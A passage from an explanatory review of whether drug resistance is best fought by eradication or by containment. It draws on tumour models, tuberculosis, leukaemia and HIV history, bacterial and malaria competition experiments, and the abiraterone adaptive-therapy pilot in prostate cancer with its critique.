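Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of mutations that defeat each drug, u is the probability of each mutation, and s is the chance that a single cell's descendants survive in the long run. This chance is only 1 in 14 because tumour cells die almost as often as they divide. If some mutations (n₁₂ of them) defeat both drugs, the expected number of doubly resistant cells is instead about M n₁₂ μ.

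For a tumour of a billion cells, μ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so about 12,700 cells resist any one drug. The expected number that resist both drugs is 0.16 if the drugs share no resistance mutation and about 250 if they share just one. Even the 0.16 overstates the risk, because most such tumours contain no doubly resistant cell and the average comes from the few in which one arose early and left many descendants.

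In simulations of tumours of this size, giving the two drugs together eradicated 99.9% of tumours when no single mutation conferred resistance to both, and 26% when exactly one did. Giving the drugs one after the other eradicated no tumours in either case.

Curing a patient means eradicating every tumour in the body. Bozic and colleagues measured all the detectable metastases in 22 other patients and calculated the chance that treatment would fail in each. The patients with the most and the fewest cancer cells, and one in between, show the range:

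| Patient's cancer | Total cancer cells | One drug fails | Two drugs fail, one shared mutation | Two drugs fail, no shared mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic, 18 metastases | 260 billion | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Colon, 14 metastases | 54 billion | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Pancreatic, 1 metastasis | 0.85 billion | 100% | 68% | 0.1% |

The last column is encouraging, but it depends on a pair of drugs that may not exist. Bozic and colleagues expect drugs with no shared resistance mutation to be hard to find, since some mutations affect pumps that expel many drugs from the cell. The results also depend on how often tumour cells divide. If they divide about once a day instead of once a week, two drugs with no shared mutation still fail in 37% of the patients.

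The model also leaves out crowding. Resistant cells grow at the same rate whether or not sensitive cells surround them, so containment could never do well in the model. This hardly matters when no cell resists both drugs, because treatment then has no such cell to free from competition. When such a cell exists, the model can't show whether leaving some sensitive cells alive would have slowed its growth.

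Patients may not tolerate full doses of two drugs, so Nyhoegen and colleagues kept the total dose constant and halved the dose of each drug when combining two. The combination was almost always better at preventing resistance than a full dose of one drug, because a bacterium that resists one drug still faces a half dose of the other. The exceptions were drugs whose effect rises steeply with concentration. Adding a third or fourth drug helped when mutations were frequent, but otherwise gave little benefit or made things worse.

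### Tuberculosis, leukaemia and HIV

Streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, failed when doctors used it alone, as this arithmetic predicts. In a British trial that began after the Second World War, patients improved for about three months, and then many got worse as resistance emerged, according to *Addressing the Challenges of Tuberculosis*. Britain's Medical Research Council then tested streptomycin with a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* reports that after 120 days, 70% of patients on streptomycin alone had resistant bacteria, compared with at most 9% of those on both drugs.

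In a follow-up trial, five grams of PAS a day relieved patients' symptoms as well as twenty grams. But after five months, 41% of the patients on the lower dose had bacteria resistant to streptomycin, compared with 7% on the higher dose. This is good evidence for Fleming's rule, and it also shows that a dose can relieve symptoms without being high enough to prevent resistance. Later drugs, especially rifampicin and pyrazinamide, shortened the treatment to six months.

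The success against tuberculosis helped persuade cancer doctors to try drug combinations in childhood leukaemia, according to *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment*. *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (Hayashi, Makimoto and Yuza, 2024) traces the history of treating the most common form. In 1948 Sidney Farber reported temporary remissions in five patients treated with a single drug. Vincristine, introduced in the 1960s, cleared all signs of the disease in about half of patients, but also only temporarily. In the first controlled trial of two drugs together, remissions lasted longer than with one, but every patient eventually relapsed and died.

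In 1962 Donald Pinkel, the first director of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, began a series of studies he called Total Therapy. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* (Omar, Basiouny and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as eradicating the leukaemic cells that remain after complete remission, the point at which doctors can no longer detect the disease. Pinkel's team therefore combined drugs that act in different ways, gave them at full dose and continued for two or three years after the leukaemia had become undetectable. They also irradiated the brain and spinal cord, where leukaemic cells were surviving the drugs. In the third study, 24 of 26 children went into remission, but half of the patients relapsed first in the nervous system.

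The fifth study, which began in 1967, used more radiation to the head and added injections of methotrexate into the spinal fluid. Of 35 children, 32 went into remission. About half completed three years of treatment, and they stayed healthy after it stopped.

The fourth study had tested the dose directly. Pinkel's team randomly assigned 42 children in remission to full or half doses of the same drugs. In children on full doses, the leukaemia stayed out of the bone marrow for a median of 33 months, compared with 16 months in those on half doses. Median survival was 34 months on full doses and 24 on half doses. But four children, all on full doses, died while still in remission, three of them from infections.

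Beyond that point, more treatment is not always better. According to the Cancer History Project, Pinkel later named acquired resistance as the main reason half of the children were still not cured, and cited studies in which higher doses failed to overcome it. A German-led trial later cut the total dose of one class of drugs by a quarter without worsening outcomes, but another trial that weakened a later phase of treatment led to more relapses.

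Survival in childhood leukaemia rose from about one in nine in the 1960s to about nine in ten in the 2000s. *Why Do Children with Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Fare Better Than Adults?* attributes this less to new drugs than to better use of old ones. Still, adding a treatment that works differently can help. *Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* reports a trial of 1,440 children in which some received chemotherapy plus blinatumomab, an antibody that directs immune cells against the leukaemia. According to the National Cancer Institute, an estimated 96% of the children given both were alive and free of cancer after three years, compared with about 88% of those given chemotherapy alone.

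These are cures, and they are the best evidence in medicine that eradicating a varied population of cancer cells can work. But treatment of the nervous system and better supportive care improved over the same decades, so the drug combinations were not the only cause. Bozic and colleagues also warn against assuming that what works in leukaemia will work in solid tumours, because the two differ in anatomy and in how they evolve.

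HIV is a much harder target. It makes an error at about three in every 100,000 bases each time it copies itself, and in an untreated patient it infects about 100 million cells a day, according to *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*. At those rates, an error occurs at any given base about 3,000 times a day. Errors at two given bases in the same copy occur about once every 11 days, and errors at three given bases about once in a thousand years. The virus can also accumulate mutations one at a time, so the last figure does not predict how long treatment will work.

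HIV evolved resistance to the first drugs in nearly all patients within six months, and sometimes within weeks. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* explains the reasoning behind the three-drug combinations that followed in 1995. Each drug alone is strong enough to make the virus decline. A virus that resists one drug therefore still declines under the other two, and never becomes common enough to make the next mutation likely. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* points out that doctors choose the three drugs so that a mutation against one does not protect against the others.

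Three-drug combinations turned HIV into a chronic, manageable disease, but the virus persists in the body, so patients have to keep taking the drugs. Some still relapse with a virus that resists all three, according to *Optimal Antiviral Switching to Minimize Resistance Risk in HIV Therapy*.

HIV treatment therefore supports only part of the case for eradication. It shows that a strong, simultaneous attack can almost stop a fast-mutating population from evolving resistance, but not that it can remove the population. The result is a form of containment, but unlike in adaptive therapy, doctors suppress the virus as far as they can and don't try to preserve sensitive virus to compete with resistant strains. *Resistance, remission, and qualitative differences in HIV chemotherapy* (Kirschner and Webb, 1997) reports simulations in which resistant strains failed to establish themselves only if the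 drugs drove the virus below a threshold. If the virus stayed above it, resistant strains quickly took over.

### When one survivor is enough

A further argument for eradication concerns what partial success is worth. If n cells survive out of N and grow back at rate r, the population returns to its old size after

ln(N/n)/r

The melanomas that Bozic and colleagues studied grew about 1% a day before treatment. At that rate, leaving a tenth as many survivors delays regrowth by about 230 days. Killing 99.9% of a billion-cell tumour delays its return by less than two years, and killing all but one cell delays it by less than six. Killing the last cell prevents its return. Bacteria that double every hour can regrow from a single survivor to a billion in about 30 hours, so an attack that falls just short of eradication gains almost no time.

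Cells that survive an attempt at eradication sometimes die out by chance. With the birth and death rates in Bozic and colleagues' model, the descendants of a single surviving cell die out 13 times in 14. But if 100 cells survive, the probability that at least one founds a lasting population is above 99.9%.

It is also hard to know when the last cancer cell is gone. Bozic and colleagues assumed that scans cannot detect a tumour of fewer than about 63 million cells. In their simulations, small tumours shrank below this limit and stayed undetectable for years before growing back. This is a reason to continue treatment well after the threat can no longer be detected, as Pinkel did.

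Complete eradication, by contrast, has a lasting benefit. In the earlier example, a contained population of 100 million cells produces a new resistant cell about once every ten generations for as long as it exists. An eradicated population produces none, which is why a child cured of leukaemia can stop taking the drugs and a patient with HIV can't.

The argument for eradication is strongest when the survivors could do unlimited harm, or when nobody can be sure of keeping their numbers tolerably low for long. But it considers only the value of complete success, which may be unlikely.

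## Whether sensitive survivors hold resistant ones back

Containment gains time only if resistant cells grow more slowly when sensitive cells surround them. Researchers have tested this by growing the two types together and apart, and the results differ between bacteria, malaria parasites and tumours.

### Bacteria held at a fixed density

The most direct test is by Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*. They grew *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in stirred vials holding 17 millilitres of liquid. Pumps added nutrients and the antibiotic doxycycline while old liquid flowed out, and a computer estimated the density of bacteria from the light they scattered. Halving the resistant strain's growth took about four times as much doxycycline as halving the sensitive strain's. Without the drug, the resistant strain grew about a tenth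 more slowly than the sensitive one.

One vial held a small number of resistant bacteria and no sensitive ones. Another held the same number of resistant bacteria, plus enough sensitive ones to bring the total to a chosen limit, which represented the tolerated burden. Every three minutes the computer checked the mixed vial and added doxycycline if the density was above the limit, until the drug reached a maximum concentration. The resistant-only vial received the same doses at the same times, so any difference between the two had to come from the sensitive bacteria. The resistant-only vial represented a perfect aggressive treatment that removes every sensitive cell at the start.

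| Limit, as a share of carrying capacity | Time until resistant bacteria alone passed the limit | Time until the mixed population passed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 25–33% | 5–8 hours | About the same |
| About 50–67% | 6–9 hours | More than 18 hours in almost every run |

At the higher limit, only one mixed population escaped before the experiment ended. When Hansen and colleagues tried a range of limits, escape time rose steeply with the limit in mixed populations but not in resistant-only ones.

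The flow through the vials probably explains much of this jump. It removed about 4 of the 17 millilitres every hour, along with the bacteria in them, which had the same effect as the constant cell death that Strobl and colleagues added to their tumour model. If the carrying capacity is in the middle of the measured range, the study's growth rates imply that, at the maximum drug concentration, resistant bacteria would increase by about 0.8% a minute in a nearly empty vial, 0.5% at the lower limit and only 0.1% at the higher one. The same crowding would gain less time in an infection where few bacteria die or wash out.

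Containment delayed the takeover by resistant bacteria but did not prevent it. Most of the bacteria sampled from mixed vials at the end of the experiment were resistant.

Sensitive bacteria can also increase resistance, by mutating or by picking up resistance genes. Hansen and colleagues never saw this happen, but their experiment was unlikely to show it because each vial started with about 270 million resistant bacteria. If one in a million offspring mutates to resistance, the balance threshold that Hansen, Woods and Read derived is only about 2,000 resistant bacteria for such a vial. Below that number, sensitive bacteria would add more resistant bacteria through mutation than they prevented by slowing the growth of existing ones. The experiment therefore confirms the prediction that sensitive bacteria help contain resistance when it is already well established, but doesn't test the prediction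 that they increase it when resistant bacteria are rare.

### Malaria in mice and in the laboratory

Huijben and colleagues tested competition inside a living body by infecting mice with *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a rodent malaria parasite, and treating them with the drug pyrimethamine.

In the first experiment, each mouse received about ten resistant parasites and a million sensitive ones. In the second, the resistant parasites were as rare as a new mutation would be. Each mouse received a million sensitive parasites and, five days later, when these had multiplied to around their peak, about 25 resistant ones, or roughly one in 100 million. Treatment began on the sixth day. Light treatment was a single dose of 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and moderate treatment was a single dose of 8. Aggressive treatment was a daily dose of 8 for five days in the first experiment and seven in the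 second. Each group began with eight or ten mice, and the analysis included five to ten of them.

Resistant parasites barely reached detectable numbers in untreated mice. The more drug the mice received, the more often resistant parasites resurged and the denser they became. The chance that resistant parasites would infect a mosquito was negligible after light treatment and 162 times higher after aggressive treatment. This is an estimate from the number of transmissible parasites in the blood, as no mosquitoes fed on the mice. Untreated mice had the worst health, but aggressively treated mice were no healthier than lightly treated ones. In the first experiment, the aggressively treated mice lost more weight early on and had a second bout of anaemia when the resistant parasites returned.

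Some mice in the second experiment received only resistant parasites. Treatment did not affect the parasites' growth in these mice, so the drug must have helped resistant parasites in the other mice by removing their competitors. This is strong evidence that competitive release can occur in a living animal, even when resistance starts out extremely rare.

The mouse experiments are weaker evidence for containment as a long-term policy. Huijben and colleagues didn't hold the parasites at a chosen level, and the mouse immune system helps to control this infection in its later stages, so the lighter treatments only had to limit the damage until then. The researchers also put resistant parasites into every mouse, so the experiments can't show how often aggressive treatment would have stopped resistance from appearing.

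In *Competitive suppression and release in artemisinin-resistant Plasmodium falciparum field isolates*, Brenneman, Qahash and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern in human malaria parasites. They grew three pairs of strains in human blood cells for 64 days. Each pair combined a sensitive strain with one that artemisinin, the main type of malaria drug, clears slowly from patients. Some cultures received a related drug for an hour on each of the first three days.

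| Sensitive strain | Resistant strain | Winner without the drug | Winner with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKK2835 | NHP1337 | Sensitive | Resistant |
| NF54 | NHP1337 | Sensitive | Sensitive, after an early lead for the resistant strain |
| NF54 | NHP4026 | Resistant | Resistant |

Only the first pair behaved as the theory of competitive release predicts. In the last pair, the resistant strain, NHP4026, suppressed the sensitive one, NF54, which grew steadily on its own but stopped increasing when the two shared a culture. The strains differed in much more than drug resistance, and NF54 has had decades to adapt to laboratory conditions, so the results are weak evidence of how much resistance itself reduces fitness. But patients also catch mixtures of unrelated strains, and a doctor who relied on the sensitive strain to suppress the resistant one would sometimes be wrong.

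### How the strength of competition decides the question

Long before these results, different mathematical models of antibiotic treatment had supported opposite conclusions about dosing. In *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance*, Colijn and Cohen (2015) showed that a single model could produce both.

Colijn and Cohen's model follows sensitive and resistant bacteria in one patient. The two strains use the same nutrients, and each provokes an immune response that kills both. Sensitive bacteria also occasionally become resistant, so they help the resistant strain as well as competing with it. Colijn and Cohen drew 60,000 random combinations of growth rates, immune strength and other quantities, and simulated a range of doses for each. They classed aggressive treatment as best if resistance fell consistently as the dose rose, and moderate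 treatment as best if resistance rose with the dose. They left out cases in which treatment did not cut the sensitive population by more than 80%.

No single quantity determined whether moderate or aggressive treatment was better. Moderate treatment tended to be better when resistant bacteria were present from the start, grew fast, withstood high drug levels and faced a weak immune system. Aggressive treatment tended to be better when resistant bacteria grew slowly or faced a strong immune system. In those cases, the resistant population relies more on sensitive bacteria becoming resistant, so killing sensitive bacteria also reduces resistance. Early adaptive therapy was based on a contrary intuition, that slow-growing resistant cells were a reason to treat less aggressively.

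The outcome depends on the net effect of these influences, which Colijn and Cohen call effective competition. To measure it, they removed 5% of the sensitive bacteria at various points in an untreated simulation and checked whether the resistant population was larger or smaller a moment later. If it was larger, the sensitive bacteria had been suppressing resistance more than supplying it. This test predicted well whether treatment would raise or lower resistance. Given one simulation of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 94% of the time.

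How much sensitive survivors hold resistant ones back explains several of the earlier disagreements. In a model by Ankomah and Levin, aggressive treatment worked better because the strains barely competed at the values they chose. It also worked better in a malaria model by Kim and colleagues, where the resistant strains were weak and competed little. Lighter treatment worked better in Huijben and colleagues' mice, which already carried resistant parasites fit enough to take over once the sensitive ones were gone. In Colijn and Cohen's simulations, small changes in several quantities at once could reverse which treatment worked better.

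The best treatment for a patient may also be the wrong one for a community. In a second model, infection with one strain partly protects people against the other, and the protection is stronger the more similar the strains are. Curing people of the sensitive strain leaves more of them open to the resistant one, so an aggressive policy can increase resistance across a population even if it never creates resistance in any treated patient. Aggressive treatment is more likely to reduce resistance across the population too when the strains spread independently or sensitive infections often turn resistant.

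Doctors can learn from this analysis what to measure, but nobody can remove 5% of the sensitive bacteria from a patient and watch what happens to the rest. Colijn and Cohen also ranked treatments only by how much resistance remained afterward, although a patient may care more about recovering quickly.

### When every cell can become resistant

The models so far treat sensitive and resistant cells as separate types. Some tumours may instead consist of cells that can all become more resistant while the drug is present, like the leukaemia cells that switched on their drug pumps. Pressley, Salvioli and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Treatment-Induced Resistance in Cancer Informs Understanding of Rapid Evolution*, compared the two possibilities using game theory. The doctor chooses when to treat, and the cells' level of resistance evolves in response. In the simplest version,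 a cell with resistance v grows at the rate

r(1 − x/K) − d − m/(k + bv)

Here x is the number of cells, r and K mean the same as in the two-type model, and d is the natural death rate. The last term is the death rate from the drug, where m is the dose, k is the tolerance every cell has from the start, and b is how much protection resistance gives. The population's resistance changes at a rate proportional to the advantage a little more resistance would give a cell.

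That advantage is mb/(k + bv)² while the drug is on and zero while it is off, so resistance doesn't change during a break unless it has a cost. A cost makes resistance fall, but usually only slowly. With the paper's values and a cost that reduces growth, the drug initially raises resistance more than a hundred times as strongly as the cost lowers it.

In the simulations, adaptive therapy paused treatment when the tumour had shrunk by half and resumed it when the tumour grew back to its original size. If all the cells could evolve resistance quickly, the tumour never shrank by half, so treatment never paused and adaptive therapy was identical to continuous treatment. If resistance evolved slowly, adaptive therapy gained only a little time. Pausing after a 20% reduction instead did not change this pattern.

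Adaptive therapy did much better when the tumour also contained sensitive cells that could not become resistant. Compared with continuous treatment, it then delayed progression by about 5% when the other cells evolved resistance very slowly and by about 55% when they evolved it very fast. The absolute delay shrank as evolution sped up, because both treatments failed sooner. The permanently sensitive cells regrew during each break and competed with the resistant ones, and the next round of treatment could still kill the sensitive cells. Adaptive therapy can therefore work even when resistance evolves fast, but it fails if no stable sensitive population remains to regrow during breaks.

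A mouse experiment by Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues, published in August 2026 as *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy*, fits this warning. The researchers, who included Gatenby, expected adaptive therapy to work better than continuous treatment. They implanted human lung-cancer cells under the skin of mice and tested alectinib on them, a drug that blocks the growth signal these cells depend on. Mice on adaptive therapy received the drug until the tumour had shrunk by a quarter, and again once it had regained half of that loss. They survived for an average of 127 days, compared with 221 days for mice on continuous treatment and 52 for untreated mice.

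The tumours were apparently too small for crowding to matter. In four of the five untreated mice, a model of unlimited exponential growth described the tumour better than one with a carrying capacity, after adjusting for the second model's extra flexibility. Estimates of the carrying capacity ranged from about 2.4 billion cells to 100 billion. Treatment began at around 250 to 300 million cells, so even on the lowest estimate the tumours had reached only about an eighth of their carrying capacity. The two-type model predicts almost no gain from containment at that size.

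Weak competition explains why the breaks did not help, but not why they did harm. The researchers propose that the cells gained resistance during treatment faster than they lost it during breaks, so each break mostly gave the tumour time to grow. In their simulations, adaptive therapy did best relative to continuous treatment when cells lost resistance at least five times as readily as they gained it. This explanation is less certain than the survival figures, because the researchers inferred the speed of evolution from tumour sizes and their models could not reproduce the rise and fall of tumours under adaptive therapy. They also used one cell line and five mice per group, and the mice lacked a normal immune system.

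Other cancer cells do compete strongly. *E2F1 mediates competition, proliferation and response to cisplatin* describes sensitive and resistant ovarian cancer cells grown together in a dish for a week. The resistant cells outnumbered the sensitive ones two to one at the start, but their number fell, and the sensitive cells overtook them by the sixth day. Cells in a small dish soon run short of space, however, so this shows that the two types can compete, but not that they do so in a patient's tumour.

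How well sensitive cells hold resistant ones back also depends on where they grow. Hansen and colleagues suspect that competition could be stronger in the body than in their stirred vials, because nutrients spread slowly and close neighbours have to share them. This helps only if sensitive and resistant cells grow side by side. If they grow in separate patches, resistant cells compete mainly with one another, and preserving the sensitive patches adds to the patient's burden without slowing the resistant cells.

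### Shared genes and shared defences

Resistant bacteria can also make their neighbours resistant. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy to another. A sensitive bacterium that competes with a resistant one may therefore also become resistant itself.

A small addition to the two-type model shows when the harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose that gene transfer creates new resistant cells at the rate τSR, where S and R are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells and τ measures how easily the gene spreads. The resistant population then grows, per cell, at

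r(1 − N/K) + τS

where N is the total number of cells. Each additional sensitive cell lowers this rate by r/K through crowding and raises it by τ through gene transfer. Sensitive cells therefore hold resistance back only if τ is less than r/K.

Mutation matters less once resistant cells are common, but gene transfer increases as they multiply because each one is a possible donor. Colijn and Cohen use a single term for both processes, proportional to the number of sensitive bacteria, so their model may understate the danger from a gene that spreads easily. If τ exceeds r/K, preserving sensitive bacteria speeds up the spread of resistance however many resistant bacteria there are.

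Resistant bacteria can also protect sensitive ones without giving them any genes. *Cooperative antibiotic response in coupled biofilm and planktonic E. faecalis communities* describes mixtures in which some bacteria carried a plasmid for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic ampicillin. These bacteria protected their sensitive neighbours, both in films attached to a surface and in the liquid above. A doctor can't easily use ampicillin to control the size of such a population, because the drug no longer reliably kills the sensitive cells, but the sensitive cells that survive can still compete with the resistant ones. According to *Spatial segregation and cooperation in radially expanding microbial colonies under antibiotic stress*, resistance gives the greatest advantage when the drug is abundant and resistant cells are rare. As resistant cells become more common, their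 enzyme protects the whole population and their advantage shrinks.

Even strong competition from sensitive bacteria may be useless if it takes more of them than the patient can survive. Bhattacharya, Stacy and Bashey (2019), in *Suppression of bacteriocin resistance using live, heterospecific competitors*, tried a different species as the competitor instead. Their target was a bacterium that infects insects, and their drug was a bacteriocin, a toxin that bacteria make to kill close relatives. After a day of high-dose treatment without a competitor, about 90% of the surviving bacteria in one culture they checked closely were resistant. A low dose with a live competitor suppressed both sensitive and resistant bacteria. A competitor that made the toxin itself worked as well without any added drug.

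These were one-day experiments in test tubes, and in a patient the competitor would have to be harmless. Containment usually relies on the sensitive members of the threat to compete with the resistant ones, but these experiments show that other competitors can slow resistant cells.

### Signs that competition is strong enough

Several measurements could show whether containment is likely to work before anyone relies on it:

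- Resistant cells grow more slowly beside sensitive cells than alone, at the same drug concentration. The *E. coli* experiment measured this directly. For tumours, *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance* describes a laboratory test that measures each type's growth in mixtures containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% resistant cells.
- One more sensitive cell slows resistant growth at least as much as one more resistant cell does. *Frequency-dependent interactions determine outcome of competition between two breast cancer cell lines* shows how to estimate this from small balls of mixed tumour cells, along with each type's growth rate and carrying capacity.
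- The population's growth per cell slows clearly before it reaches the tolerated burden. In *E. coli*, a limit of at least half the carrying capacity was enough and a limit of a third or less was not, but the figure will differ elsewhere.
- Resistant cells are already numerous enough that their own division adds far more of them than new mutations do.
- Gene transfer is rare. Researchers can check by mixing marked strains and counting how many sensitive bacteria become resistant.
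- The two types live close enough together to share nutrients or space, which samples from several parts of a tumour or infection could show.
- After a break in treatment, the drug works about as well as it did before. If each round of treatment shrinks the population less than the last, the breaks are not restoring enough sensitive cells.

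## Adaptive therapy in cancer patients

Doctors have paused a drug in men with advanced prostate cancer and checked whether it still worked when they restarted it. Prostate cancer suits this test because its cells release a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) into the blood, so a blood test every few weeks gives doctors a rough measure of how much cancer is in the body, without a scan.

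Prostate cancer cells usually need testosterone. Once the cancer has spread, doctors start by cutting off the body's supply, but in nearly all men the cancer eventually grows again, often because some of its cells have begun to make testosterone themselves. The drug abiraterone blocks an enzyme that these cells need to make it. In time the cancer becomes resistant to abiraterone as well, and in the drug's main trial, scans showed renewed growth after a median of 16.5 months.

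Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, modelled the disease as a competition between three kinds of cancer cell. Some make testosterone, some use testosterone made by other cells, and some need none. Abiraterone deprives cells of testosterone, but the independent cells survive. In the simulations, continuous treatment removed the independent cells' competitors, and they soon took over. Stopping the drug once PSA had halved kept them rare for much longer. The team, which included Gatenby, tested this schedule in a pilot trial that began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida.

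### One patient's cycle

Patient 1012 had cancer in his bones and a PSA of 4.17 nanograms per millilitre before he took any abiraterone. His treatment went through these steps:

1. He took 1,000 milligrams of abiraterone a day, with the steroid prednisone, until his PSA fell below half its starting value, which for him was about 2.1. Only men whose PSA fell this far could join the trial.
2. He stopped taking abiraterone. The treatment that suppressed the rest of his testosterone continued, as it did for every man in the trial who had not had surgical castration.
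3. He had a blood test and a clinic visit every four to six weeks, and scans every twelve weeks.
4. When his PSA was back at 4.17 or above, he restarted abiraterone, and the next cycle began.

By the time of the 2017 report, one patient had taken 21% of the abiraterone he would have taken under continuous treatment. He was still cycling on and off the drug more than 1,800 days into the trial. Other men's cycles lasted from three months to over a year. Zhang and colleagues attribute this variation in cycle length to cells that depend on testosterone from neighbouring cells, because PSA rises again faster in tumours that have many of them.

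If a scan showed growth during a break, the protocol had the patient restart abiraterone, stay on it until the scans improved, and then return to cycling. If his PSA did not halve after a restart, he stayed in the trial until scans showed the cancer growing. Patients taking the drug left the trial when scans showed growth or their general condition worsened.

### What the pilot found

The first report covered 11 men who had been in the trial for more than ten months. Four of them had reached a third cycle, and in all four PSA again fell by more than half, so the drug was still working after two breaks. Scans had shown progression in one man, at month 11. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the median time to progression was at least 27 months. The men had taken an average of 47% of the standard dose, with a range of 21% to 87%.

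Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, followed the trial to the start of 2022, when it had 17 patients. They compared these patients with 16 men at the same hospital who had taken abiraterone continuously and whose PSA had also fallen by more than half.

| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous therapy |
|---|---|---|
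| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive | 7 | 0 |
| Still cycling without progression | 4 | 0 |
| Abiraterone taken, compared with continuous dosing | 54% | 100% |

The four men who were still cycling on and off treatment had been in the trial for about four and a half to six years. Zhang and colleagues cite an economic analysis that estimated savings of $70,000 per patient per year.

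Two of the paper's figures need correcting. The discussion puts the time patients spent off the drug at 54%, but according to the results section they were off it for 46% of the time and on it for 54%. The more serious error is in the p-value for the survival difference, which the paper gives as less than 0.001. The hazard ratio for death was 0.41, which means that men on adaptive therapy died at about 41% of the rate of the others, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 0.83. An interval that wide corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The difference is still statistically significant, but the evidence against chance is weaker than the paper implies.

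### Mistry's critique and the reply

In *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (2021), the pharmacologist Hitesh Mistry argued that the first report had not shown any benefit and objected to both of its comparisons.

One of these comparisons was with the 546 men who took abiraterone in its main phase III trial. Within 11.1 months, half of those men had a rise in PSA that met the trial's definition of progression. If the 11 men in the pilot were like them, about half should also have progressed by then, but only one had. The probability of one or none progressing is 12 in 2,048, or 0.6%, which matches the p-value in the 2017 report. The arithmetic is right, but the two groups were not alike. Men entered the phase III trial before taking any abiraterone, so it included some who never responded to the drug. The pilot took only men whose PSA had already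 halved, and such men would probably do better on any schedule. Despite this criticism, the 2025 review *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* still compares the pilot's 27 months with a standard-care figure of 16.5.

The comparison with the 16 men at Moffitt avoids that problem, since they had responded too, but Mistry objected that the report gave no information about their health. Several blood measurements predict how long a man will do well on abiraterone, including haemoglobin, alkaline phosphatase and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). Without these measurements, nobody could tell whether the men on adaptive therapy had been less ill to begin with. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a proper randomised trial had shown otherwise.

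Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, called these questions legitimate and said they had asked the same ones. They agreed that both comparison groups were imperfect and described the study as a proof of concept. They also published details of each patient. The two groups had similar Gleason scores (a grade of how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope), sites of spread and starting PSA. All the men had haemoglobin above 10. Doctors had not routinely measured LDH in the comparison group, and Zhang and colleagues gave no figures for alkaline phosphatase.

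This answers part of the objection. With 16 or 17 men in each group, only a very large imbalance would be statistically significant, so the lack of a significant difference in Gleason score or PSA is weak evidence that the groups were similar. A peer reviewer of the 2022 paper noted that the sample was too small for an analysis that adjusts for several factors at once. The men also chose their own treatment, and those who volunteer for a trial with monthly visits may be fitter or more determined than those who decline. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues wrote that some men in the comparison group had been treated before the trial opened, but the later papers describe all of them as eligible men who chose standard care.

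The protocol may also have favoured adaptive therapy. A man whose cancer grew on a scan during a break could stay in the trial, restart the drug and return to cycling. A man on continuous treatment had no such option. If the analysis also did not count growth during a break as progression, this rule accounts for part of the 19-month gap.

Survival is a stronger result than progression because it doesn't depend on how progression is defined. The gap between median progression and median survival was 25 months with adaptive therapy and 17 with continuous therapy. This gap isn't the same as the median time from progression to death, but the men on adaptive therapy also seem to have lived longer after their cancer progressed. Adaptive therapy may have left them with less resistant tumours. They may also have been healthier from the start, or received better drugs afterwards. According to the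 reply, some of them later joined trials of new treatments.

The pilot shows that the protocol is feasible and that abiraterone can keep working through repeated breaks, for more than five years in a few men. It also offers promising evidence that the breaks prolonged patients' lives, but that conclusion could easily be wrong.

### Why earlier treatment breaks made no difference

A large randomised trial, SWOG 9346, had already tested breaks in hormone treatment by comparing continuous with intermittent testosterone suppression in men with newly diagnosed metastatic prostate cancer. After a median follow-up of 9.8 years, neither had proved superior.

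According to Zhang and colleagues, every man in SWOG 9346 began with about eight months of continuous treatment, and doctors allowed a break only if his PSA had then fallen below 4. The average starting PSA in the abiraterone pilot was about 30. A man who started at 30 would have had his first break at 15 in the pilot, but in SWOG 9346 his PSA would have had to fall by 87%. Zhang and colleagues argue that by the time a break was allowed, treatment had killed so many sensitive cells that too few remained to compete with the resistant ones. They simulated a schedule of this type for two model patients. Resistant cells took over at exactly the same time as under continuous treatment in one patient, and only slightly later in the other.

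They make a similar objection to another randomised trial of intermittent treatment, which used fixed eight-month periods. In their simulations, periods of that length let resistant cells become dominant.

The explanation fits the theory of containment, but Zhang and colleagues produced it after the results of SWOG 9346 were known. Reproducing a known result is an easier test of a model than predicting a new one. SWOG 9346 does show that breaks are not enough by themselves, but it tested a different treatment at an earlier stage of the disease, so it can't settle whether breaks from abiraterone help.

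Adaptive therapy adjusts treatment to the tumour's response, rather than to a fixed schedule as in intermittent therapy. SWOG 9346 had elements of both, because it treated patients for a fixed period and then used PSA to decide who could stop. The important difference from the pilot may have been how far the tumour had to shrink before treatment could stop, more than whether doctors tracked its response.

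A simulation in *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* supports this reading. The model tumour fills 75% of its carrying capacity, 1% of its cells are resistant, and progression is defined as growth to 20% above the starting size.

| Schedule | Days to progression |
|---|---|
| Maximum dose throughout | 355 |
| Pause after a 50% fall, restart at the starting size | 442 |
| Well-chosen fixed schedule, repeating every 15 days | 719 |
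| Pause after a 2% fall, restart at the starting size | 750 |
| Dose adjusted up and down to hold the size steady | 754 |

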